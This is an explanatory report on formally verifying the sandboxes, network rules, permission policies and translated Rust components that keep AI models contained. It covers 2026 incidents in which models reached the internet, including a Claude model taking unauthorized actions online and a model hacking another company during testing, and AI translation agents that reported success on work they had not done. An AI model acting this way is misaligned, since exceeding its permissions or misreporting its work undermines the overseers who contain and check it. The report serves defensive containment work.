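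DeepMind tested the specification by putting two old bugs, which Signal had already fixed, back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is more informative than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents had not found the right argument. The proofs show that the specification excludes at least these two real mistakes. Moon and Varshney's pipeline has a similar check, but a language model invents the mistakes for it. Anyone designing a specification for a sandbox could test it the same way, using the sandbox's own past bugs.

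DeepMind has also published the proof files, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), so outsiders can run the proof checker and read the theorem statements. For an AI laboratory, proofs about encryption code would mainly help keep thieves out. They could protect model weights in transit between machines, but an agent with permission to send messages can send them just as easily over a verified connection.

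Zellic's work shows how much harder proofs become on an ordinary x86 Linux system. Before a C program reaches `main`, its own first function, the C library must prepare memory and choose among versions of its routines. Leip estimates that glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase as musl on RISC-V. For `strcmp`, a routine that compares two pieces of text, the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The glibc version for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, because it is optimized for speed.

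Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September 2026, using AI models guided by human experts, and released their first results on 30 October. Their theorem covers a program's execution from when Linux loads it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but even then it limits what the program may do, including what it may write to its output.

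The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the researchers' virtual machine, because glibc chooses its routines to suit the processor. In a data centre with several generations of chips, the same file could run different instructions on different machines, and the theorem would apply to only some of them. The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it and that Linux never refuses its requests for memory. An operator who limits each sandbox's memory might well violate that last assumption.

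Zellic has so far published only a research preview, not a catalogue of verified software. Still, building a working model of x86 programs under Linux and using it to prove a useful property took only about six weeks. These methods don't seem to be limited to RISC-V, which was probably a convenient starting point.

### From safe tests to a safe sandbox

If Claude had proved every fuzz test in OSS-Fuzz, an operator would still not know that an agent could not leave its sandbox. The main reason is that the theorems are about hostile data, whereas a sandbox has to deal with hostile programs. The two guarantees look like this:

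- **Fuzz test:** for every input *d*, the test program handles *d* without a memory error.
- **Sandbox:** for every program *p*, nothing that *p* does inside the sandbox affects anything outside it, except through permitted routes.

A proof that an image library is safe does not cover a program that the agent writes and runs alongside the library. Linux has to stop that program, and Anthropic's proofs assume the behaviour of Linux rather than prove it.

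The two guarantees are closer for an interpreter, because it receives programs as data. If a fuzz test passes its input to a WebAssembly interpreter, "every input under 64 MB" means every WebAssembly program under 64 MB. Claude could then use the same method to prove that none of these programs can corrupt the interpreter's memory. That would cover much of what a sandbox needs, with far less human work than the vWasm compiler took. The method would be harder to apply to fast engines that generate machine code while they run, because the generated instructions do not appear in the compiled file. SafeJIT shows that AI can verify such engines too, at least a small one designed for proof.

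Each theorem also covers only the functions that its test calls, in the order and with the settings that the test uses. For example, an image library might have a verified test that opens and closes a picture, while a server that uses the library also resizes the picture before closing it. The theorem would still be true if the resizing code had bugs. A better test would use part of its input to decide which functions to call, in what order and with what values. A proof would then cover every sequence of calls that fits in 64 MB. This is the kind of test to prove for a component that an agent can call as it likes.

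Many harmful failures also happen without a crash or memory error, as when a file server gives an agent somebody else's data. But the theorems do rule out failed assertions, so developers can add other requirements to the test as assertions. If they want a file server to open only files in the folder /work, they can assert this just before the server opens a file. Proving that the test never fails then includes proving that the server never opens a file outside /work.

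Secrecy needs a slightly different test, because noninterference compares two possible runs of a program and an assertion normally sees only one. The test can get around this by doing the same thing twice:

```
test(request, secret1, secret2):
    x = answer(request, secret1)
    y = answer(request, secret2)
    assert x = y
```

If this assertion holds for every request and every pair of secrets, the answer cannot depend on the secret. A proof attempt would fail for the message store that revealed whether another user's slot was full, because a full slot in *secret1* and an empty one in *secret2* would give different answers. The test does not cover how long each answer takes, and a program that remembers earlier requests would need a test with sequences of requests. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that the existing tests do this, but the method would need no new theory.

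Threads are a more serious problem. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs at the same time as others and shares their memory, and Anthropic's and Zellic's proofs assume that a program has only one. Suppose one thread checks that *i* < *n* and is about to read item *i* when another thread shortens the array. The check was correct when it ran, but the read now goes past the end. A proof has to allow for every possible order of the threads' steps. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and real programs take millions of steps. Researchers use invariants about shared memory and locks to avoid checking each order separately, as Amazon did for the Nitro Isolation Engine. Although image decoders can often run without threads, kernels and hypervisors on modern servers need them, so the method would need a substantial extension before it could cover the layers that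 enforce most sandboxes.

It could already be useful for the smaller programs at the edge of a sandbox that read whatever an agent sends, such as network filters, file servers and the software that parses agents' requests. The fuzz-test theorems are about trusted programs like these that handle hostile data. An AI company also controls how it builds these programs, so it could remove several of the mismatches that limit the theorems for everyone else. It could build in a simple C library, run one thread per process, add processes for more capacity, and reject any message over the proved size. The company would still need a model of its own processors, which Zellic and DeepMind have begun to supply, and tests that define what the filter must never let through.

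## Automated translation of C into Rust

A company that builds its own filters and file servers could also move them from C to Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors without anyone writing a proof. Until recently, this cost too much for software that already worked. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of old code, or $1,000 a line. AI can now produce the new code for a few cents a line, but establishing that it behaves like the old code is harder.

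### What Rust prevents and what it allows

Programmers chose C for kernels, hypervisors and drivers because it is fast and gives them exact control over memory. A driver, for instance, may have to operate a device by writing particular bits to a particular address. Many safer languages use a garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory while the program runs and can interrupt the program at bad moments.

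C code refers to memory through pointers, which are only addresses. C does not record how much memory is allocated at an address or whether the program has already freed it, so programmers must track both themselves. Wallach manages research on translating C at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He estimates that roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors in C or C++.

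Rust needs no garbage collector because its compiler works out when to free memory. Each value has one owner, such as a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but the compiler rejects any program that might use it after it has been freed, or change it while other code is reading it. The program also checks each array index against the array's length as it runs. Safe Rust therefore rules out buffer overflows, the use of freed memory, and threads that change the same data without coordination.

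Rust's memory safety does not rule out logic errors. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's new Rust tools, which include the basic commands for copying and deleting files. None concerned a memory error. A Rust program may also stop abruptly when it meets a case its programmer thought impossible, and such a stop caused an outage at the network company Cloudflare in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that memory safety does not protect agent frameworks from bad decisions on permissions or malicious add-ons.

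Rust's guarantee also excludes code marked "unsafe", where a mistake can corrupt memory that the safe code uses.

### Recovering what a pointer means

This C function, invented for illustration, takes a pointer and a length and stores them in a message:

```
struct message { const char *text; size_t len; };

void set_text(struct message *m, const char *text, size_t n) {
    m->text = text;
    m->len = n;
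}
```

The code does not specify that `n` is the length of `text`, which part of the program must free the text, or how long the text must stay in memory. If the caller frees it too early, the message still points to the old address, and the next function to read the message gets whatever the program has since stored there.

A literal Rust translation keeps the same pointers and the same danger:

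```
struct Message { text: *const u8, len: usize }

unsafe fn set_text(m: *mut Message, text: *const u8, n: usize) {
    (*m).text = text;
    (*m).len = n;
}
```

An idiomatic translation, the kind an experienced Rust programmer would write, uses Rust's own types:

```
struct Message<'a> { text: &'a [u8] }

fn set_text<'a>(m: &mut Message<'a>, text: &'a [u8]) {
    m.text = text;
}
```

The type `&[u8]` holds the address and the length together. The label `'a` requires the text to last at least as long as the message, so a program that frees the text too early no longer compiles.

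This version works only if the rest of the program is compatible with it. Suppose the C program reuses one block of memory for each new text, so that older messages change whenever a new one arrives. Rust forbids changing the text while a message borrows it, so the translator would have to restructure the callers. It could instead give each message its own copy, which is always safe, but older messages would keep their old text. The translator has to read the callers to determine which behaviour the program needs.

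*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a translated function that should append the first *n* bytes of a text to a buffer. The Rust version ignores *n* and uses the length of the whole text, so a request to append one byte of "hello" appends all five. This is memory-safe, but in a program that sends data out of a sandbox, it would disclose text that the C version withheld.

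### Rules, language models and combinations

The best-known rule-based translator is C2Rust, from the companies Immunant and Galois. It converts each C construct, including pointers, into the nearest Rust equivalent, much like the literal translation above. *ORBIT* (2026) compares it with two language-model systems on 24 open-source C programs of about 200 to 3,600 lines. The last column covers only the translations that compiled.

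| Translator | Method | Compiled | Passed its tests | Average share of unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | Fixed rules | 15 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 69.6% |
| CRUST-Bench | A language model with three rounds of repair | 11 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 0.7% |
| ORBIT | Several AI agents with automatic checks on each | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0.1% |

ORBIT's agents translate one function at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. Ordinary software checks each step, because agents sometimes report success on work they haven't done. With some models, an agent replaced the marker for unfinished code with a to-do comment.

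Intel's tool, IDEAS, gives the language model less freedom. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe its procedure:

1. Ordinary software divides the C code into functions, data structures and global variables, and sorts them by dependency.
2. For each item, it collects the Rust code already translated and examples of C code that use the item. These examples help the model work out what a pointer means.
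3. The model writes the Rust version. Every file begins with an instruction that makes the compiler reject unsafe code, and the model tries again if the compiler objects.
4. The model also writes a wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code. If the project has tests, they run on the mixed program before the translation continues.
5. Once everything is in Rust, the tool removes the wrappers, which are the only unsafe code.

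Another approach is to start with C2Rust's output and have a language model make it safer. C2SaferRust did this for several standard Linux utilities. In Hassnain's tests of four of them, C2Rust's versions agreed with the original C, but the model's rewrites introduced nine defects. Because of one defect, the command for showing the last three bytes of a file showed the last three lines instead. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a combined approach now in development. The rationale is that C2Rust produces unsafe, verbose code and language models alone are unpredictable.

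### Checking that the two programs agree

A correct translation should satisfy this condition:

for every input *d* on which the C program's behaviour is defined, rust(*d*) = c(*d*)

The C standard leaves some behaviour undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and permits any result when it occurs. A safe translation often has to behave differently from the original on inputs that trigger undefined behaviour. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the translation should reproduce what the compiled C program does or stop with an error, but they consider a silent change of behaviour the most dangerous option. For a containment filter, stopping is usually better, provided no traffic can pass while the filter is down.

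The simplest way to check a translation is to run the C program's existing tests on the Rust version. Old projects often have few good tests, but AI can now write more. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. On average, the tests for each library exercised 88 per cent of the branches in its code and cost $13. They were as useful for guiding translations as tests written by experts.

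Differential fuzzing runs the C original and the Rust translation on many generated inputs and compares the results. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, and checked the new version this way. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version kept the original's speed but that the translation still needed human oversight. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) adds a second AI agent that looks for inputs on which the two programs produce different results.

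These checks often catch fewer faults than their success rates suggest. Hassnain re-tested the published translations of 11 AI-based systems against the original C and found faulty translations from all 11. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the published check never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the fault. The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught only 20 to 91 per cent of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the system.

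Some of these systems date from 2024 and used much weaker models, so the number of defects is a poor guide to current translators. The weak checks matter more, because a better model does not fix a test that never runs. Full comparisons worked when somebody ran them. One system's fuzzer correctly rejected all six faulty files that Hassnain found, but its developers had released them as successes anyway.

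Even a proof tool can pass a wrong translation. VERT, one of the 11 systems, uses a tool called Kani that checks every input up to a limit. One function in its test set should calculate *n*(2*n* − 1), but the Rust version calculates *n*², so for *n* = 3 it returns 9 instead of 15. The check gave the C version only the inputs 0 and 1, for which the two formulas agree, and a mistake in the setup prevented the check from reaching the comparison. VERT's records still list the function as passed.

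*Heimdall* (2026) uses formal verification to move eBPF programs to Rust. Linux runs these small programs inside its kernel, often to filter network traffic. Of the 34 translators Hassnain surveyed, only Heimdall had tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

Claude's work on fuzz tests suggests a more general method. Somebody could write a test that runs the C and Rust versions on the same input and asserts that the outputs match. A proof that the test never fails would establish that the two versions agree on every input up to the size limit. But it would also have to show that the C version makes no memory error on any of those inputs, so a company with that proof could keep the C code. Full equivalence proofs therefore make most sense when the company wants Rust for other reasons, such as safer maintenance.

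### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

DARPA's TRACTOR programme began in June 2025 with six teams. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes the goal as automatic translation with the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would produce. Okhravi and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory judge the results on correctness, safety, style and speed. They test correctness by comparing outputs and do not claim to prove it.

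Safety is hard to quantify. The evaluators count the operations that need unsafe code, but the count does not show whether those operations were necessary or whether the program uses its safe parts. One team produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, but the wrapper repeated all the work and never called the safe function.

The first set of tests had 150 programs, none of which requested memory while running. The second has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, which request and free memory and share data between functions. It leaves out concurrency, assembly code, and data structures whose parts own each other in a circle. Kernels commonly use all three, so even a perfect score would not show that a tool can translate a kernel.

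After the first evaluation, Wallach thought it was too early to name a leading team. Intel has published its own results on the second set. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and feedback from the tests during translation, IDEAS produced Rust versions that passed every test for 75 of the 80 projects, compared with 73 without that feedback.

Intel's larger trial was on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git and one of TRACTOR's test projects. IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. Translating some 4,600 items cost an average of 55 cents each, or about $2,500 in total, a little over 2 cents per line of C. Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately did not use the library's tests, to find out how hard the result would be to repair.

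The new program compiled, but several Git commands crashed immediately. In one place, the program compared the addresses of two objects when it should have compared their contents. The model had also left several file functions as empty stubs, which the compiler accepts. Repairs took another $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of a person's time. The program then completed its benchmark script without crashing, and one of the commands that had crashed gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. That is very little money and labor, though the benchmark tests only part of the library.

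In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose automatically translating society's most important open-source libraries into Rust. They want a dedicated research organization to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030, with $100 million from the US government. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the proposal, argues that the market will not do this by itself, because companies have reasons to secure their own code but nobody is responsible for the shared libraries they all depend on.

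The budget comes to $1 a line, over 40 times what Intel paid for its first draft of libgit2, so it could cover a lot of checking. Each new library needs someone to adopt and maintain it, and maintainers may be harder to find than money for tokens. *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, from daily.dev, lists the shortage of Rust experts and the search for funding among the project's main challenges.

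### Larger translations from other languages

Some companies have used AI to move much larger programs to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents ported the software that runs GitHub's coding agent, producing 800,000 lines of Rust now in production. This is the most relevant case for containment because such a runtime controls how an agent's requests reach files and tools. Botmonster Tech reports that the Copilot port took three months, and that agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from 535,000 lines of Zig code to Rust in 11 days.

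Anthropic has rewritten in Rust the Python service that handles customers' requests to Claude. Python already prevents most memory errors, so the main benefit was speed. *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) reports that producing the code was easier than proving that it worked.

These projects show that size is no longer the obstacle, but none of them is a kernel or hypervisor. Linux and Windows are keeping their C and adding Rust around it. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* recounts that a Microsoft engineer announced a goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". But Briefly's *The great programming transformation* quotes a clarification: "Windows is not being rewritten in Rust with AI."

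### Translating C or proving it in place

The alternative is to leave the C alone and prove that it has no memory errors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) shows that AI has made this feasible for a small kernel. The researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly that was not designed for verification. They produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq about the compiled kernel, or about 240 for each line of source code. Unlike the fuzz-test proofs, this proof accounts for memory shared between processor cores. People still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

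A proof adds nothing to a program's running time, whereas Rust's run-time checks can slow a program down. However, *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) notes that results vary by project and that some Rust libraries are faster than their C counterparts. For most filters and file servers, the difference in speed is unlikely to determine which approach to use.

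Rust is easier to maintain than verified C if the company controls the code and has engineers who can read Rust. The compiler repeats its checks at every build, whereas a change to verified C may require new proof work. But if outside developers keep changing the C original, the company must translate each later fix or go without it, so a component they change often is usually better left in C.

Direct hardware access strengthens the case for proof over translation. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that a program that uses assembly or calls a low-level hardware library can't be translated entirely into safe Rust. A recent fix to Linux's KVM hypervisor illustrates the problem. In a table used by AMD's interrupt hardware, an entry could keep pointing to memory that KVM had freed (Kernel Dispatch, *Linux mainline*, 2026). Rust's compiler tracks the program's own references, but it can't track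 what separate hardware will read. A Rust version would need some unsafe code here, and somebody would have to prove that code correct or review it very carefully.

Companies can also have AI find and fix bugs in the existing C. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, this is already happening on a large scale in Linux. It is the quickest way to improve a kernel of that size, but it cannot show that no memory errors remain.

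### Which components could move

The best candidates for translation are programs that parse untrusted data, which also suit fuzz-test proofs. Wallach calls parsers the outer edge of every program's attack surface and suggests that handwritten ones in C and C++ may account for 80 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. Translated parsers are also easy to compare with the originals, because most parsers just turn an input into an output. An AI laboratory could translate many of them now, provided that it ran differential fuzzing on new inputs and planted bugs to test whether the fuzzing found them.

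File servers and agent frameworks are also realistic candidates for translation, though their tests must cover sequences of requests and changes to files. For drivers, a laboratory could translate most of the logic and keep a small unsafe part that accesses the device.

Translating a whole hypervisor or the Linux kernel is much less attractive, because it would take a great deal of checking and the parts that matter most for isolation would still contain unsafe code. A laboratory would probably do better to copy Amazon's design and use Rust only for the small component that controls memory.

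Even there, the most important property would still have to be proved, because safe Rust does not guarantee it. Suppose the programmer of the page-mapping function in the Nitro example forgot to check whether page *p* was already in use. The code would still compile, because Rust treats the table as ordinary data and *p* as a number, but one virtual machine would gain access to another's memory.

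Rust makes the proof easier. A safe function that receives the only mutable reference to some data cannot alter anything else without the caller's knowledge, so Rust already guarantees much of what Amazon needed separation logic to prove. Verus uses these guarantees, and *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that generates Verus proofs automatically. After translating a component, people can therefore concentrate on specifying what it must enforce, such as which pages a virtual machine may use, which files a server may open and which messages a filter may let through.

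## Network and permission settings at AI laboratories

A filter written in Rust and proved correct still enforces only the rules its operator gives it. If one of those rules mistakenly lets a sandbox reach the internet, the filter will pass the traffic, as its specification requires. AI companies disclosed several containment failures in 2026, and most of the causes they gave were settings of this kind.

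### What failed in 2026

In July, the isolation between OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and the internet failed because of software flaws in shared infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In September, the isolation of an OpenAI training environment failed because of a faulty network setting, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes three incidents at Anthropic, in which the boundary between an outside partner's test machines and the internet failed, to a wrong setting. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta also blamed a wrong setting, by the same partner, for giving one of its models internet access during a test.

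In a fifth case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The proofs about seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine would probably not have prevented any of these failures. Only the July incident was attributed to flawed software, and a proof about a kernel or hypervisor does not cover the shared services that run on top of it. Those services would have needed their own proofs, based on a specification strict enough to exclude the flaws. In the cases caused by wrong settings, even correct software would have enforced those settings.

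These disclosures are too few for statistics, and a company can report only what it notices. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organizations it had managed to contact had not detected anything.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has responded partly by training frontier models without live internet access, a change that Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before each wider stage.

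日本時事新聞 describes three boundaries around this training. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the host computer, and network and cloud controls cut the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these boundaries.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch the company built that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The switch works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function. The delay occurs because the infrastructure stores the results of permission checks for a short time. If Control Room goes down, model output stops.

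The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The plan for safety cases is less advanced. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

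None of this is formal verification, but the ban on internet access makes formal verification easier. "No training machine can reach the internet" is a short specification with no exceptions, and a solver can check it against the network's settings. The result would also be good evidence for a safety case, because the laboratory could rerun the check whenever the settings changed.

### Turning permissions into logic

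Amazon has the most experience with this kind of checking. AWS customers control access to their files and machines with policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny certain requests. A request *r* succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does:

allowed(*r*) = (*A*₁(*r*) or *A*₂(*r*) or …) and not (*D*₁(*r*) or *D*₂(*r*) or …)

Here *A*₁(*r*) means that the first "allow" statement matches the request *r*, and so on. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates a policy into a formula like this and passes it to automatic solvers such as Z3. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described the tool in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018).

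Suppose a laboratory has two statements:

1. Allow accounts in the group "agents" to read files whose names begin with `data/`.
2. Allow every account outside the group "guests" to read files whose names begin with `weights/`.

Whoever wrote the second statement was thinking of employees and visitors. To check it, the laboratory asks the solver for a request that satisfies

allowed(*r*) and account(*r*) is in "agents" and file(*r*) begins with `weights/`

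The solver returns an example, such as the account `agent-7` reading `weights/model-1`, because an agent's account is not a guest account. If the laboratory adds a statement denying agents all access to `weights/`, the solver proves that no such request would be allowed for any possible file name.

The same method can compare two policies. Before a change takes effect, the laboratory can ask for a request with

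new(*r*) and not old(*r*)

If the new settings would allow no request that the old ones refused, the change gives nobody any new access and might not need a person's approval. If there is such a request, the reviewer sees a concrete example of it instead of having to work out the effect of the new text. This would be particularly useful where AI agents propose many small changes a day and the people who approve them tire.

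Zelkova is probably the most heavily used formal method in this field. Rungta (2022) reported in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* that its use had grown from a thousand solver queries a day to a billion in five years. One reason is that most customers never write a specification. Instead, Amazon automatically runs standard checks, such as whether a storage folder is open to the public. Checking a new policy takes users almost no work, because Amazon formalized the policy language once for everybody.

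### Can the training machine reach the internet?

Permissions determine which requests a service accepts. Amazon has a separate tool, Tiros, for network rules, which control whether machines can exchange data at all. Tiros combines a formal description of how AWS networks behave with a snapshot of one customer's machines, routes and firewall rules (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, 2019). It then uses existing solvers to determine which connections are possible, without sending any traffic. Amazon uses Tiros to check its own services and in a feature of Amazon Inspector, a security service available to millions of customers.

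A small invented network shows the principle. A training machine, *T*, gets its data from a storage server, *S*. A download machine, *D*, collects data sets from the internet and puts them on the storage server. An arrow means that one machine may send data to another, and the network blocks everything else:

- *D* → internet
- *D* → *S*
- *S* → *T*
- *T* → *S*

The question is whether anything sent from *T* could end up on the internet, possibly after passing through other machines. Two rules define what "reach" means:

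- *x* reaches *y* if *x* → *y*.
- *x* reaches *z* if *x* reaches *y* and *y* → *z*.

*T* can send only to *S*, and *S* can send only to *T*, so nothing from *T* can leave the set {*T*, *S*}, however many times the two machines pass it back and forth. The internet is outside the set, so nothing from *T* can reach it. The set is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proofs, except that a computer can find it without help.

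Now an engineer adds one rule so that the storage server can confirm which files have arrived:

- *S* → *D*

The set {*T*, *S*} no longer works, because an arrow leads out of it to *D*, and *D* can send to the internet. The tool now answers yes and returns the route *T* → *S* → *D* → internet. The new rule mentions neither the training machine nor the internet, so an engineer reading it on its own would have no reason to object.

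The laboratory might never have had the safe version on an ordinary network, because most connections carry replies. Allowing *D* to open a connection to *S* usually lets data flow from *S* to *D* as well. An analysis of containment has to include data flow in both directions unless something prevents replies, such as a physical one-way link.

A person can check three machines without a solver, but rules in a real network apply to ranges of addresses and to ports, the numbers that identify which program on a machine a message is for. The older type of internet address allows about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of source address, destination address and the two ports. A solver treats the addresses and ports as unknowns in a formula, as it does with file names in a policy.

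The example also assumes that each intermediate machine will pass on anything it receives. This worst-case assumption is sensible for containment because the answer "no" then stays true even if the software on those machines has flaws. Checking only for direct connections would miss the new route, since no rule connects *T* directly to the internet.

A laboratory that finds this too strict could check a weaker condition. OpenAI wants its network to withstand the compromise of any single workload or supporting service. If *T* is already hostile, a laboratory could check whether compromising one more machine would open a route. With the rule *S* → *D* in place, it would not, because both *S* and *D* would have to forward the data. If the laboratory added *T* → *D*, compromising *D* alone would open a route. A program can run this check for each machine, and for each pair if the laboratory wants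 a wider margin.

Anthropic writes that carefully validating every internet path before its tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A reachability tool can do this check, and running it before each test would take little effort. Some laboratories already organize their settings in a way that suits such a check. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes blocking outgoing connections by default, listing the permitted exceptions, and using private links to keep that list short.

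A laboratory that rents its machines from Amazon can use Amazon's tools, but one with its own data centres needs a formal model of its network equipment and access rules. Building the model takes expert work, though far less than a proof about the code inside the equipment, and the laboratory can reuse the model for every later change.

### Language models as authors of the rules

Language models increasingly write the policies and questions, but early results with network settings were poor. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, 2023) found that GPT-4's drafts had serious errors in syntax, network layout and meaning. They then connected the model to checking tools that pointed out specific mistakes. With this feedback, it needed about one human correction for every ten automatic ones when translating settings between two manufacturers'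 formats, and one for every six when writing a routing policy for several machines. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so these error rates are out of date. The procedure is still useful, because a solver's counterexample gives a model the information it needs to correct a rule.

The solver cannot help if the model misunderstood what people wanted. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues at Amazon studied this problem in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). In their system, a language model translates written company rules into logic, with optional help from a person. To check whether a statement follows from the rules, the system translates the statement several times and checks whether the translations mean the same thing. Its soundness was above 99 per cent, meaning it very rarely accepted a statement that did not follow.

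That is a good result for checking a chatbot's answers about company policy, but a containment boundary needs a better one. If a laboratory had 2,000 permission rules and 1 per cent were wrong, there would be 20 mistakes, and one could be enough to open a route through the boundary. This comparison is rough because the test did not involve permission rules.

Translating a rule more than once could work well for permissions too. Suppose the rule is "agents may not read test results while a test is running". One translation might block all results while any test is running, and another might block only the results of the test in progress. A solver would find a request on which the two disagree, such as an agent asking to read the results of test 1 while test 2 is running. The person who wrote the rule could then decide what it should mean without reading any logic. But if every translation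 contained the same misreading, the solver would find no disagreement.

A policy can also fail by applying to nothing, like the rule about an empty list in the PocketFlow experiment. Solvers can detect many such mistakes in access policies. For each "deny" statement, the laboratory can have a solver search for a request that the policy would allow only if that statement were removed. If no such request exists, the statement has no effect, and its author probably intended something else.

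### Unlisted connections and legitimate access

Policy and network analysis relies on declared settings. It may give a wrong answer if someone connects a machine to a second network without recording it, or if a switch does not follow its configured rules. Laboratories therefore also need to test real machines, for example by attempting outside connections from each sandbox and checking that they fail. Such tests can find an unrecorded connection only if they happen to try it, so the two methods work best together.

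Settings are harder to check when an outside company controls some of the machines. The misconfigured machines in Anthropic's incidents belonged to a partner's test environment, and neither company knew that the machines had internet access. Even a correct analysis of Anthropic's own settings would not have covered them. A laboratory could close this gap by requiring its partners to supply their settings in a form it can analyse, or by running the tests on its own network.

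A more basic limit is that a solver could confirm exactly what access a model has, but could not predict what the model will do with legitimate access. When OpenAI moves a model from research to use by staff, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and some of its internal systems. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on training the model to behave well and on monitoring it. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

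Policies like those in the Zelkova example also allow or deny each request separately. After an incident with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI explained that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A policy can include some history, such as a daily limit on the data an agent may send, and a solver can analyse that limit if the policy language can express it. But a solver could analyse a general rule against harmful outcomes only if harm were defined precisely enough. OpenAI instead rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, and paused internal use of the model while it did so.

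## Inference servers and secure data centres

Sandboxes and network rules restrict the commands an agent issues. The model runs on a separate inference server, which holds the weights and turns each prompt into a reply. Many customers and agents share such a server, and their text passes through a lot of complicated code that changes often. A company needs to know that the server keeps each user's text separate and uses it only to run the model.

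### From a prompt to a reply

A model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a sampler picks a token, usually with some randomness. A scheduler selects which requests the accelerator works on at each moment. It normally combines many requests into a batch, so that each time the accelerator reads the model's weights from memory, it can use them for the whole batch.

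The server keeps intermediate results for every token it has processed, in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. These results depend only on the text up to that token, so two requests that begin with the same instructions can share the results for those instructions. This makes the cache memory shared between users, and a bookkeeping mistake could mix one customer's document into another customer's answer.

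Small programs on the accelerator do the arithmetic, each running in thousands of threads at once. Engineers also call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel, so "GPU program" is a clearer name. The layers below them are the driver, which the server uses to control the accelerator, and the accelerator's own firmware.

Researchers have now verified a scheduler, a cache and a set of GPU programs together in a research system. Their proofs assume that every layer below these components works correctly.

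### Keeping other users' requests out of an answer

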